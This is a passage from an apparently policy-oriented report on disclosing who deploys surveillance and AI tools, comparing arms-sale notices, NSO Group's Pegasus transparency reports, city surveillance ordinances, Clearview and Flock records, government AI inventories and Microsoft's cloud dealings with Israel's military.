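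Stating the purpose matters far more for AI than for arms. A reader of the Greek notice can guess what an anti-personnel missile is for, so vague wording about deterrence does limited damage. The name of a general-purpose model gives no such clue, as the reports from Venezuela showed. Purpose is the weakest part of arms notices, so they would be a bad template for that part of an AI register.

Arms law has stronger rules on upgrades and resale than any that apply to AI. For ten years after a notice, the administration must report to Congress if it enhances a weapon's technology before delivery. In July 2026 it sent such a report about munitions and other systems for Canada's drones, nearly three years after the original notice. AI providers replace their models within months, so a register entry would need similar updates. A foreign government also needs permission to pass on American weapons,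 and the administration must notify Congress of large transfers. A provider could require similar permission in its contracts with integrators, but nobody could enforce that requirement on an open-weight model.

Several governments named Ukraine as a customer, and named the weapons, while it was fighting, which weakens the claim that naming a military customer is always too dangerous. Governments may accept publicity for weapons partly because it can help them. Greece's missiles, for example, can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about them. An army doesn't deter anyone by announcing that it uses a language model to analyse intelligence, so it has less reason to agree to publication even where the risk is small.

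## Spyware: vendors' transparency reports that do not name customers

Spyware is software that its operator secretly installs on someone's phone to copy messages and other data. A police force that uses it has even less to gain from publicity than an army that uses a language model, because suspects who hear about it may change how they communicate. NSO Group, an Israeli company, licenses the best-known product, Pegasus, to intelligence agencies, police forces and armies. It does not name these customers, but in 2021 it began publishing transparency reports with totals. Its record is therefore a useful test of how well aggregate disclosure works without customers' names.

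### Why NSO keeps the names secret

According to NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2021* (2021), customers "mandate strict confidentiality" from every company that serves them, because they infiltrate criminal and terrorist networks and publicity could warn the people they are investigating. NSO also depends on the Israeli state, which controls Pegasus exports as it does weapons exports. NSO Group's *Transparency and Responsibility Report 2023* (2024) explains that the company needs licences from the Ministry of Defence both to market and to export Pegasus, and that the buying government must sign an end-user declaration addressed to the ministry.

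These reasons justify less secrecy than NSO practises. As with the military's use of Claude, protecting operations is a weaker reason for hiding that a country's police have the product than for hiding particular operations. NSO partly chooses the terms of its contracts, although a government that disliked them could buy from another vendor. Amnesty International (2021) reviewed letters from NSO and its owner at the time, Novalpina Capital, and concluded that the two companies had withheld information they could have published even under Israeli law.

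NSO reported that it refuses to sell to more than 55 countries in 2021 and 58 in 2023, but neither report names them. Naming them would not break any customer's confidence, because NSO has no customers there. Publishing the list might offend some governments, but it would still leave well over a hundred countries as possible customers.

NSO discloses a little more about satisfied customers. The 2023 report quotes a "Western European client" who used Pegasus in a kidnapping case and freed the hostages, and it gives the month of the message. Another client from the same region describes breaking up a drug-trafficking group. The report gives no comparable details about the misuse that led NSO to drop customers.

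The secrecy also applies to people whom a customer has wrongly targeted. NSO says it cannot tell them what happened or how it responded, or even confirm that it works with the customer in question. A journalist who suspects that her government hacked her phone can complain to NSO by email, but NSO will not tell her whether she is right.

### The reports of 2021, 2023 and 2026

NSO's chief executive introduced the 2021 report as the first of a yearly series. The second, dated 31 December 2023, came two and a half years later. NSO issued its latest on 7 January 2026, and The Record's *Spyware maker is hijacking diplomatic efforts to limit commercial hacking* describes what that report left out.

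| | June 2021 | December 2023 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 60 in 40 countries | 56 in 31 countries | No total |
| Business refused on human rights grounds | About 15% of new Pegasus opportunities in a year; over $300 million to date | About 10% of new opportunities since 2021; over $80 million a year | No number of refusals |
| Customers cut off | Five after misuse investigations since 2016, and five more over human rights concerns; over $100 million lost | Six suspended or terminated in two years; $57 million lost | No number of customers |

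The older figures are hard to compare because NSO changed the periods and categories it used. The figures are also sometimes inconsistent within a single report. The 2021 report says in one place that NSO opened 12 investigations of misuse in a year. Elsewhere it says that NSO received 12 reports of misuse, investigated five and set aside the other seven, mostly for lack of information. NSO dropped the customer after one of the five investigations.

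A percentage in the 2021 report is more misleading. NSO wrote that allegations of misuse over three years amounted to less than 0.5 per cent of the times customers had used Pegasus. But most targets never discover the spyware, so they cannot allege misuse, and the true rate could be much higher. The figure is also hard to reconcile with NSO's statement in the same report that it "has no visibility into its usage", because NSO must have had at least an estimate of how often customers used the system to calculate the percentage.

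Even so, the totals gave outsiders a basis for questions. Between 2021 and 2023 the number of countries fell by nine while the number of customers fell by only four. A journalist could ask NSO which countries had gone, and whether it had left them over abuses or lost the business for other reasons. Readers of the 2026 report can't ask similar questions because they don't know how many customers NSO has now.

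The Record asked NSO for comment several times and got no reply. NSO's usual reasons don't easily explain the omission, because it had already published the same kinds of totals twice under similar contracts and licences. Israel might have tightened its rules since, but NSO hasn't said so. A company that discloses voluntarily can stop or disclose less, as OpenAI did when it cut back its description of how it enforces its usage policy.

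Critics doubted the reports from the start. In Amnesty International's *NSO Group's new transparency report is "another missed opportunity"*, Danna Ingleton of Amnesty Tech said that the 2021 report "reads more like a sales brochure". She objected that NSO had ignored remedies for victims and left out some of the lawsuits against it. NSO has also used the reports to lobby. Its American lawyers took the 2023 edition to a meeting with a congressional staff member in January 2024, and a copy is on public file only because US law requires agents of foreign clients to register such material.

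### Identifying customers from infected phones

Most of what the public knows about Pegasus customers comes from people who examined victims' phones. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found with high confidence that someone had used Pegasus in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protest movement (*Targeting Democracy*, 2026). The SHARE Foundation, which worked on the case with the Citizen Lab, called it part of the biggest wave of spyware surveillance in Serbia yet (Starks, *Pegasus, NoviSpy variant spyware found on devices of Serbian activists*, 2026). Amnesty had already found in February 2025 that someone had used Pegasus against two Serbian journalists.

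Traces on a phone can identify the spyware product, but investigators need other evidence to identify the customer. The Serbian state is an obvious suspect in Đokić's case, and Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the campaign group Access Now, told The Record that Israel had approved sales to Serbia. But approval to sell to a country does not show which agency operated the software or who ordered the hacking.

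A list of targets by country does not reliably identify the customers. An agency may have a licence to monitor phones abroad, and NSO's reports list the territory in which a customer may use the product among the terms NSO sets. A country may also have several customers. NSO's totals for 2023 average nearly two per country, so a reader who correctly guessed the state might still pick the wrong agency.

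The Polish case shows both difficulties. Donald Tusk, now the prime minister, was president of the European Council in Brussels for most of 2019, when the Polish state intercepted his conversations with his lawyer, Roman Giertych. A list might have put Tusk in Belgium if sorted by location, or in Poland if sorted by telephone number. The Citizen Lab confirmed in 2021 that Pegasus had infected Giertych's phone at least 18 times between September and December 2019.

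Only a Polish investigation established the scale of the operation. Prosecutors allege that the former government used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022, according to Smalley (2026), in *NSO Group had 'full access' to data collected through spyware*. In December 2026 they announced charges against nine people. By then, voters had replaced that government with one that had strong political reasons to investigate. Targets can't count on such an investigation in countries where the same party stays in power.

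AI systems would be harder to trace in this way. Pegasus runs on the victim's own phone, where a specialist can find it. Apple also warns customers when it detects signs of such an attack, as it did with a Serbian prosecutor who had investigated corruption. The welfare agency's claim-sorting tool runs on other people's computers and leaves nothing on the claimant's phone to examine. If neither the agency nor its suppliers disclose the tool, outsiders are far less likely to discover it than to discover Pegasus.

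### What WhatsApp's lawsuit revealed

Meta's messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO for using its system to deliver Pegasus. A California court found NSO liable in December 2024. In May 2025 a jury awarded $447,719 in compensation and just over $167 million in punitive damages, according to Access Now's *NSO to pay $168 million in damages to WhatsApp*. A later ruling ordered NSO to pay $4 million and barred it from targeting WhatsApp's users, Tech Policy Press reports.

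NSO had long maintained that its customers alone operate Pegasus. But court documents cited in Amnesty International's *Ruling against NSO Group in Whatsapp case a "momentous win"* (2025) describe NSO as the party that "installs and extracts" the data. An NSO spokesman, Gil Lanier, had said in 2024 that neither the company nor its employees could see the intelligence that Pegasus gathered. The documents and Lanier's statement could both be true if NSO's servers deliver the software and carry the data automatically, without any employee reading it.

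A lawsuit is a slow way to get such information. WhatsApp's suit against NSO took about six years to reach a verdict, even with Meta's resources. NSO repeatedly failed to hand over key evidence, including the Pegasus source code, and the judge sanctioned it, according to Security Affairs. Individual victims, who have far smaller budgets, have also sued, and The Citizen Lab lists many of their cases in a public tracker.

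### Can a vendor publish what it cannot see?

Suppose a national police force licenses Pegasus from NSO to investigate drug trafficking, with permission to monitor up to 20 phones at a time within its own country. NSO knows the force's name, the crimes, the territory and the limit because they are all in the contract. But by its own account, NSO would not see an officer enter the number of a journalist who has been writing about police corruption.

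NSO could still find out afterwards how a customer had used Pegasus. The 2023 report describes a log inside each Pegasus system that records what every operator did and which devices they targeted. The customer cannot alter the log. NSO may read it during an investigation if the customer agrees, and may suspend a customer that refuses to cooperate. NSO also sets each system's limits and can shut it down remotely with a "kill switch", and the report says the customer cannot reverse the shutdown.

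A vendor in NSO's position could publish each customer's name and licensed purpose without seeing any operations. It could also publish how many times it asked to read a customer's logs and how often customers refused. Its lack of visibility prevents it only from naming the targets, and that list should not be public anyway, because publishing it would let the targets of lawful investigations escape and would identify targeted journalists as police suspects.

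Whether NSO sees more than it admits is still disputed. In October 2026 Polish prosecutors said their experts had found that data left Poland through foreign servers under NSO's control. This gave NSO the technical ability to read the data, but the prosecutors had no evidence that it had done so. On 2 December Tusk wrote that NSO "had full access" to the information. He wrote this just after a closed parliamentary meeting on the investigators' final report, so he may have seen evidence that the public hasn't. Based on what the prosecutors had published, their narrower statement is safer to rely on than his.

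In *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping* (Starks, 2026), Amnesty's Elina Castillo Jiménez said NSO's internal documents show that the company runs the infrastructure for delivering Pegasus and monitors customers' systems. Amnesty had earlier found evidence that Intellexa, which sells a rival product called Predator, kept remote access to its customers' systems. Castillo Jiménez said governments have to trust vendors' assurances with "no transparency nor independent audit".

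Vendors have commercial reasons to deny that they can see what customers do with their spyware. An intelligence agency will not want a foreign company reading its files, and a company that knew about an abuse might be liable for it. But NSO emphasizes how much control it has when it talks to human rights critics. Anthropic likewise stressed compliance in public and its lack of control in court.

NSO, unlike Anthropic, describes a way to check afterwards on customers who do secret work. If its description is accurate, a supplier can sell software for such work, stay out of the customer's daily operations, and still arrange to inspect a reliable record when someone alleges misuse. An AI provider could ask for the same arrangement, though the Pentagon might well refuse. The arrangement also works only as long as the supplier is prepared to lose the contract. By its own figures, NSO has lost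 a good deal of revenue this way.

### Resellers and licensing officials

Spyware vendors sometimes sell to agencies through other companies. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024), from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, maps connections between 435 entities in 42 countries. NSO works with "business partners" and has them fill in questionnaires before it approves a sale. A ministry's purchasing records might therefore show a payment to a little-known local company without mentioning Pegasus.

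The software firm in the welfare example similarly hides the agency from the AI provider. With Pegasus, export controls at least mean that the vendor knows the final customer, because Israel will not license the export until the importing government signs the declaration.

Israel's Ministry of Defence thus has something close to a confidential register of Pegasus customers, and NSO says the ministry has refused it licences in "several instances". But the ministry is also part of a government with diplomatic interests in the sales. According to Smalley, Israeli officials pressed NSO to resume its contract with Saudi Arabia after the company had paused it over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Krapiva says Israel has also approved sales to the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan and Rwanda. Officials with access to a confidential register may have little wish to stop the abuses they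 find in it, and the public can't check what they did.

NSO exports some other products from Bulgaria. To the extent that these count as dual-use goods, they appear only in the EU's published totals.

### Paragon's move to the stock market

Another vendor, Paragon Solutions, which makes Graphite, may soon have to disclose more because of its investors. In January 2025, WhatsApp revealed that someone had used Paragon's spyware to target about 90 WhatsApp users. Several journalists and human rights workers then came forward as targets. Here too, the victims were told by the messaging company rather than the vendor.

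The American private equity firm AE Industrial Partners owns Paragon and has merged it with REDLattice, a cyber defence company. The combined business earned $267 million in the year to June 2026, 29 per cent more than the year before, according to *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026). REDLattice plans to list on the Nasdaq around the end of 2026 by combining with a company already listed there.

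It will then have to file public reports with the US securities regulator. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Smalley that this would make accountability easier, since shareholders can vote on how the company behaves or sell their shares. She also saw the listing as a bad sign for governments that want to limit the spread of spyware, because it shows investors expect the business to grow.

The filings should give outsiders regular figures on revenue and risk, and unlike NSO, a listed company cannot drop required figures when it likes. But the filings may contain little about customers, because securities rules are meant to serve investors and require companies to name customers only in limited circumstances. Investors want to know whether the company depends heavily on one buyer, but a journalist whose phone has been infected with Graphite wants to know who infected it, however small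 that customer's contract was.

### The Pall Mall Process

France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring governments, companies and campaigners together over commercial hacking tools. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is its main text so far. States that support the code accept it as "voluntary and non-binding".

The code is firmer on oversight than on transparency. Under it, governments should record each decision to use such tools and have a court, legislature or other independent authority review their use. That authority should have enough money and technical knowledge to understand the tools. In Poland, such a body could have asked, years before a new government did, why the state was listening to an opposition politician's lawyer.

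The section on transparency is mostly about helping governments and companies understand their own supply chains. It suggests know-your-customer requirements for vendors that sell to governments, which would help with resellers. It recommends only that states explore "appropriate transparency" about how they control exports, purchases and use, and it allows them to weigh this against commercial sensitivity, policing and national security. It does not recommend that states or vendors name customers.

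Under the code, licensing officials should collect this information, because they should limit each export "to a specific end-user and for a defined lawful and legitimate purpose". Such a licence would already contain what a deployer register needs. A state could therefore publish a register of its exports, perhaps after a delay, without asking vendors for new information. If the customer were a foreign police force, the delay would protect current investigations, but probably not the exporting state's relations with that force's government.

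The complaint about reputations arose when the process later turned to companies. NSO made a submission to an open consultation and then, in the January 2026 report, presented its participation as evidence of responsible conduct. Officials from both host countries told The Record that they had not invited NSO. A British official added that a submission did not indicate compliance, and a French official pointed out that French judges were still investigating Pegasus.

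John Scott-Railton of The Citizen Lab called this "process abuse" and wanted the organisers to disqualify NSO. Castillo Jiménez would exclude companies with such a record until they had shown a commitment to reform. Many participants would rather keep them involved in the hope of changing them. There is also a worry that strict guidelines for companies would drive the worst vendors underground, where outsiders would learn even less about them.

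Rand Hammoud of Access Now asked the organisers for "clear criteria" on which companies may take part. One criterion could be that companies publish their numbers of customers, refusals and terminations every year, using the same categories. NSO did most of this in 2021 and 2023, so it could hardly argue that the requirement is impossible to meet. Đokić would still not learn from these figures who had hacked his phone, because they do not name customers.

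## Police surveillance and government AI: disclosure by the public body that uses the system

A law could require each police force to publish a list of the surveillance tools it uses, whereas spyware vendors choose what they publish. The requirement would apply however the force obtained a tool, as does the EU's duty to register high-risk systems. Many American cities have passed laws of this kind, and the United States, Britain and the Netherlands publish inventories of the AI systems and other algorithms that their public bodies use. The main weakness of this kind of disclosure is that each public body decides what to report about itself.

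### City laws on surveillance technology

At least 15 American jurisdictions had adopted surveillance ordinances by 2021, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group. Most follow a pattern described in *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. Before a department acquires a surveillance tool, it writes a report on the tool's likely impact and a policy for its use, and the elected council votes on the purchase. Many of the laws also require annual reports.

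San Francisco's 2019 law covers even a device that anonymously counts visitors entering a park. Under the original procedure, a department that wanted one sent an impact report to the city's technology committee, which used it to draft a policy. The committee and the department had to post both documents online at least 30 days before the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, considered them. The Board could approve the policy only if it found that the benefits outweighed the costs and that the policy protected civil liberties. Residents could read what the device was for and object before the city started using it.

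*The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, found that compliance was patchy. By August 2024 the city had 53 approved policies, but it was still using 31 technologies from before 2019 without an approved policy. The police had 22 of these, including GPS trackers and reconnaissance robots. The law lets departments keep using older tools until the Board votes on a policy, so they can delay without losing them.

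San Francisco departments submitted their annual reports on time for all 12 technologies the auditors checked, but some reports were nearly empty. The Fire Department wrote only that "The technology has been used according to policy" in its report on drones. The police reported how many alerts their gunshot detectors had triggered but not how many were correct. San Jose, which has a similar system, reported that 64 per cent of its alerts during most of 2023 were real gunshots and 19 per cent were false alarms. San Jose also had four full-time employees and one part-time working on privacy and AI, whereas San Francisco had assigned one person to run its ordinance.

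The biggest gaps are in law enforcement. San Francisco's district attorney and sheriff can exempt a technology by certifying in a letter that compliance would obstruct their investigations or prosecutions. Together they have exempted 48 technologies, arguing that the required documents would help criminals avoid detection. That argument is serious for some tools, such as those that gather information from websites, but much weaker for the sheriff's body-worn cameras and wearable alcohol monitors, since the people wearing the monitors already know about them. In March 2024 voters also let the police try out new technology for up to a year before proposing a policy.

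The San Francisco Controller's Office suggested keeping sensitive details confidential while still requiring policies and reports from these departments. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the police commissioner can withhold details of a tool's current use on safety grounds, but the city must release them in the next annual report after the danger has passed (City of Cambridge, 2019).

### Secrecy agreements for phone trackers

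Local police in the United States have also had to sign non-disclosure agreements with the FBI before they could buy cell-site simulators. These devices, often called Stingrays after one model, imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to them and reveal their locations. The New York Civil Liberties Union sued to obtain the 2012 agreement with the sheriff's office in Erie County, New York. The agreement required the office to seek the dismissal of a criminal case, if the FBI asked, rather than reveal information about the device.

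A public body that has agreed to keep its use of a system confidential cannot also publish an honest inventory of the systems it uses. A disclosure law therefore has to override confidentiality clauses, or suppliers and other agencies can use contracts to block disclosure.

### Clearview AI's leaked customer data

Clearview AI sells a tool that compares a photograph of a face with billions of images scraped from social media. The company never disclosed who used the tool, according to BuzzFeed News. In January 2020 its chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said it was working with 600 law enforcement agencies. Soon afterwards Clearview confirmed to Business Insider that someone had gained unauthorised access to its entire customer list.

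BuzzFeed News then obtained internal records from an unnamed source. The records listed about 2,900 institutions in countries from Australia to Saudi Arabia, with the number of log-ins and searches for each. That total is far higher than Ton-That's figure partly because it included companies, university security departments and organisations where an employee had only tried the tool.

Reporters later contacted the American public bodies in the data. BuzzFeed News reported that 337 confirmed that their employees had tested or used the software, 210 denied any use, and 1,159 did not respond. Agencies that acknowledged the use often said that the employees' superiors had not known about it, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Public agencies using facial recognition software without oversight* (2021).

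So a police chief could have compiled an inventory in good faith and left Clearview out. Clearview knew about the log-ins, which makes this the best case for requiring the supplier to disclose as well as the deployer. The number of searches would matter in such a list, because readers need to distinguish a force that used the tool daily from one where a single detective tried it once.

The 210 denials are hard to interpret. Some of the bodies that issued them may have been hiding their use of Clearview, and others may not have known about it. The data could also have contained errors, and Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed its authenticity.

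### Flock Safety's portals and search logs

Flock Safety, which sells cameras that read vehicle number plates, is more open about its customers. In 2021 it launched its first "transparency portal", a public web page about one customer's cameras. A portal shows the local agency's policies and general figures, such as the number of vehicles detected and searches made, according to Atlanta Community Press Collective's *Flock Safety’s license plate readers used for immigration enforcement* (2025).

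Those totals don't show whom the police were searching for or why. The evidence about immigration came mainly from Flock's search logs, in which officers have to give a reason for each search. Police in Danville, Illinois, released their logs in response to a public records request. In *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows*, 404 Media counted more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had made for federal authorities or with a possible immigration focus. Some officers entered only "immigration" or "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement) as the reason.

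ICE had no contract with Flock and got Flock data by asking local police to search for it. Even a complete list of Flock's customers would therefore have left out the agency many residents most wanted to know about.

One town's logs could reveal so much because a nationwide search is logged by every network it covers. 404 Media's *Florida’s Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* reports that searches by Florida's wildlife officers, some with civil immigration enforcement as the stated reason, each covered more than 5,000 networks. If the wildlife agency refused to release its records, a reporter could ask any of those thousands of towns for theirs.

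Police forces also learned from the logs what others were doing with their cameras. In Denver, the first search for ICE took place in June 2024, but the police kept sharing data with the national network until April 2025, when they restricted access under pressure from the council and residents. The ACLU of Colorado found that they continued to share data with other forces in the state, including one in Loveland that had let a federal agent use its search portal. In Washington state, the University of Washington's *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025) found that the Border Patrol apparently had access to data from at least ten local agencies that had not explicitly authorised it.

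After Flock reviewed its logs, its chief executive, Garrett Langley, wrote in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025) that some of the company's public statements about federal agencies had "inadvertently provided inaccurate information". Flock had run limited pilots with Customs and Border Protection and with Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE. Unlike Anthropic with its customers on Amazon Bedrock, Flock could see what its customers were doing, but it apparently hadn't looked closely enough before making those statements.

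### The security argument over Flock's logs

When a website began to collect the released logs in one place, Flock emailed its customers about the risks, including those to officer safety and "investigative integrity", according to Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* (2026). Have I Been Flocked is a campaign site, and its comments on the email are hostile, but it quotes the email at length. Another article on the site, van Pelt's *The Burden of Compliance Shouldn't Stand in the Way of Public Safety*, reports that Flock introduced features that reduce transparency and appeared to block a site that gathered data from the portals.

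Flock's concern is reasonable for some details. A suspect who found his number plate in a recent entry would learn that the police were looking for him. But a town could remove the plates, or delay publication as Cambridge does, and still disclose which agency made each search and the reason it gave.

Police explanations are also hard to check without the records. In 2025 a Texas sheriff's office searched Flock's network for a woman who had had an abortion. The office said it was looking for a missing person and was worried about her safety, and Flock publicly repeated this. According to The Independent, public records later showed that officers had been investigating a death.

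Flock has since paused its federal pilots, barred federal agencies from nationwide and statewide searches, and let customers block outside searches related to civil immigration enforcement or abortion. Officers must also choose an offence category instead of typing a vague term such as "investigation".

The new filters may reduce what residents can learn. Flock says its products keep audit reports indefinitely, according to Security Systems News' *Flock Safety defends local control*. But cameras do not store or log searches blocked by their filter, according to Flock Safety's *Does Flock Share Data with ICE?*. A town that turned on the immigration filter would protect drivers from immigration searches, but its log would presumably not show how often other police forces had attempted them.

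### The American inventory

The US government requires its agencies to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The latest edition, for 2025, came out on 14 April 2026. It lists 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The total includes projects still in development, and agencies had deployed or were piloting only 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

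The growth since 2024 is hard to measure. The total rose by 105 per cent from the first count for that year, but by about 70 per cent from the later count of 2,133 that FedScoop reported. An increase can also reflect better reporting rather than more use of AI. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mainly because it began to report research projects it had previously left out, its spokeswoman said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

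Reporting rules from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) exclude the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, national security systems and most basic research, so they would not have disclosed the military's use of Claude. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, such as drafting documents or summarising long reports, unless a use is "high-impact". This seems sensible, since an entry for every office that drafts letters with a chatbot would make the more important entries harder to find.

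An agency can withhold an AI use from the public only on legal grounds, such as the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, it must publish the rest. OMB bars agencies from withholding information to prevent embarrassment or hide inefficiency. These rules are stricter than San Francisco's exemption for its sheriff, but each agency still decides whether its own uses can be withheld.

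The form has a field for the vendor's name but none for the underlying model. For high-impact uses already in operation, it also has a field for whether people can appeal. An applicant refused a federal benefit could therefore learn from the inventory whether the agency has set up an appeal process.

Some agencies publish incomplete inventories of the AI they use. In 2023 the FBI listed its use of Amazon's image-recognition service Rekognition, but the Justice Department's 2024 inventory did not include it. The department acknowledged that its 315-entry inventory for 2025 was incomplete because of legal limits on sharing information, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The GAO, Congress's audit office, had earlier told 15 agencies to add required information to their inventories.

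The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, listed 238 uses of AI in January 2026, 86 of them in law enforcement, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Reporters had been unable to determine who supplied an app that immigration agents use to check people's identities. The list showed that it was the Japanese company NEC, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*.

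FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes the department's July revision of its AI inventory. The revised version listed a translation tool for immigration interviews as in use since June 2025, although the January version had listed it as not yet deployed. The department also deleted the entry for an airport security assistant without giving a reason. When it reclassified a system for checking travellers' identities as not high-impact, it erased the answers about safeguards that it had already published.

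### Two ICE entries compared

Two of ICE's entries from January show why it matters whether an entry names the model. The first describes a tool that reviews and scores job applicants' résumés. It names OpenAI's GPT-4, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). A rejected applicant could learn from the entry that ICE uses a model to score candidates, and who developed it. If researchers found that GPT-4 gave lower scores to older people, the applicant's lawyer would know to ask ICE about it. The entry also showed that ICE had started using the tool that month, before finishing the tests that are supposed to precede deployment. ICE had retired the tool by July.

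The other entry covers a Palantir product that sorts and summarises tips from the public. It describes the models only as commercially available large language models not trained on the agency's data. Someone reported to ICE by a neighbour could learn that a language model may have summarised the accusation, but not which one. If researchers discovered that a particular model often misread sarcasm as a threat, they could not tell whether ICE's tool was affected. When President Trump ordered agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, readers could not tell from the entry whether the order applied to the tip system.

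Both entries fit OMB's form, on which agencies need to name only the vendor. Palantir could easily supply the missing detail if ICE required it. If Palantir often switches models, it could list all those in use and tell ICE when the list changes.

### The British and Dutch registers

Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing algorithmic tools, has produced far fewer entries than the American inventory. There were 125 when *Designing transparency for government AI* appeared in 2026. The UK government says central government bodies must publish a record of any tool that deals directly with citizens or significantly influences decisions about them, with narrow exemptions such as national security. The totals don't show which government uses more AI, because the American inventory also includes research and projects still in development.

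The British record for the chatbot GOV.UK Chat is unusually clear about suppliers. Anthropic provides the language model, which runs in the government's own Amazon Web Services account (DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*). The record identifies the provider, the cloud company and the deployer together, which neither the EU's high-risk database nor the American form would guarantee.

By the end of 2025, British departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified as of March that year, not counting their associated public bodies. Readers have to rely on the departments to have identified every tool. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages local councils and other organisations outside central government to publish, so the regional welfare agency in the earlier example might not have to publish anything.

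The Dutch register covers many more organisations. It had 1,421 algorithm descriptions by April 2026 and 513 participating organisations by June, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). It started with 109 descriptions in December 2022. Many of the algorithms are much simpler than a language model. In one entry, for example, the health inspectorate describes a decision tree that helps it choose which new care providers to examine first. Such an entry has no commercial model to name, but the care providers still have good reason to want to know about the algorithm.

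The Dutch government has published unusually direct evidence of the gaps in its algorithm register. It told parliament that in 2025 the tax authority counted 84 algorithms it considered significant enough to register, but had published only 35 of them. The finance ministry expected the tax authority to finish in 2025 and its benefits office in 2026. According to a separate government letter, parliament had already passed several motions complaining about slow progress, and ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. Publishing the number of unregistered systems helps readers judge how far to trust the register.

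### Checking an inventory against a provider's list

The Clearview leak let reporters compare a supplier's records with its customers' own accounts. If AI providers published lists of their government customers, outsiders could make the same comparison routinely. A mismatch wouldn't prove wrongdoing, but it would give them a specific question to ask.

| Mismatch | Possible innocent reason | Possible problem | Example |
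| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The provider lists an agency, but the agency lists no use | The use is exempt, or the agency reports it collectively | Staff use the tool without approval, or the agency is hiding it | The 210 public bodies that denied using Clearview |
| The agency names a model, but the provider does not list the agency | The agency bought access through an integrator or cloud company | The provider's list is incomplete | The welfare agency, if it named the model behind its claim-sorting tool |
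| The provider's date is much earlier than the agency's | The agency signed the contract long before it used the system | The agency reported the system late | ICE's translation tool, which ran for a year before the inventory showed it in use |
| The agency drops an entry, but the provider still lists it | The agency uses the same service for something exempt | The agency has stopped reporting a system it still uses | The FBI and Rekognition, if Amazon's records showed continued use |

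A list of customers' names alone would be little help. A White House official said at an event covered by FedScoop that over three quarters of the largest federal agencies had each given at least one major chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, to 10,000 or more employees. ICE built its translation tool with Microsoft's Azure cloud service, but readers would learn little from finding ICE on a list of Microsoft's customers. The provider would have to add at least the product and the date, and preferably the customer's stated purpose.

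The two lists would also need a shared identifier, such as a contract number. The American form used to include a field for the contract number, but OMB replaced it with one for the vendor's name for 2025, according to FEDmanager's *OMB Issuing Updated Guidance on AI Use Cases*. Some agencies also fail to maintain the identification numbers that let readers follow an entry from year to year. If OMB restored the contract number, outsiders could match many entries to spending records that are already public, even if no provider published anything.

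For sensitive uses, an auditor could compare confidential versions of the agency's and the provider's lists and publish only the number of mismatches and the reasons for them. The GAO has compared agencies' inventories with the official reporting rules. If it also had providers' records, it could look for systems that agencies had left out. Integrators such as Palantir would have to supply their records too.

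Even if the two lists had matched exactly, they would not have shown the searches that local police made for ICE on Flock's network. Reporters found those searches in the search logs.

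## Cloud services: what a supplier can see and say about its customers

Flock could read the reason an officer typed for each search, but a cloud company usually has no such record. It rents out storage, computing power and AI tools, which customers use to build their own systems, and it generally promises not to look inside those systems. Microsoft's dealings with Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, are an unusually well-documented example of what a cloud company can still find out about its customers.

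### Microsoft's statement of May 2025

In January 2025, +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft* drew on commercial records from Israel's Defence Ministry and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. The documents showed that dozens of army units, including Unit 8200, had bought services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. In the first year of the war in Gaza, translation accounted for about half of the ministry's average monthly use of Azure's AI services, and OpenAI's GPT-4 for about a quarter. The documents did not specify what any unit used these tools for.

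A month later, *Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) reported that the military's use of the two companies' AI in March 2024 was nearly 200 times higher than before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. +972's figure for the same month was 64 times the pre-war level. The two figures may use different baselines or units. Neither shows what the military wanted the tools for. An Israeli intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the military used Azure to compile, transcribe and translate material from mass surveillance, including phone calls.

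Microsoft reviewed the matter with help from an outside firm. In May, Microsoft (2025) announced that after interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents, it had found "no evidence" that the military had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. It also said that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or see into the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply.

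Both limits are real, but neither applies to data that a customer stores on Microsoft's Azure servers, where reporters next found the recordings.

### Phone calls in a Dutch data centre

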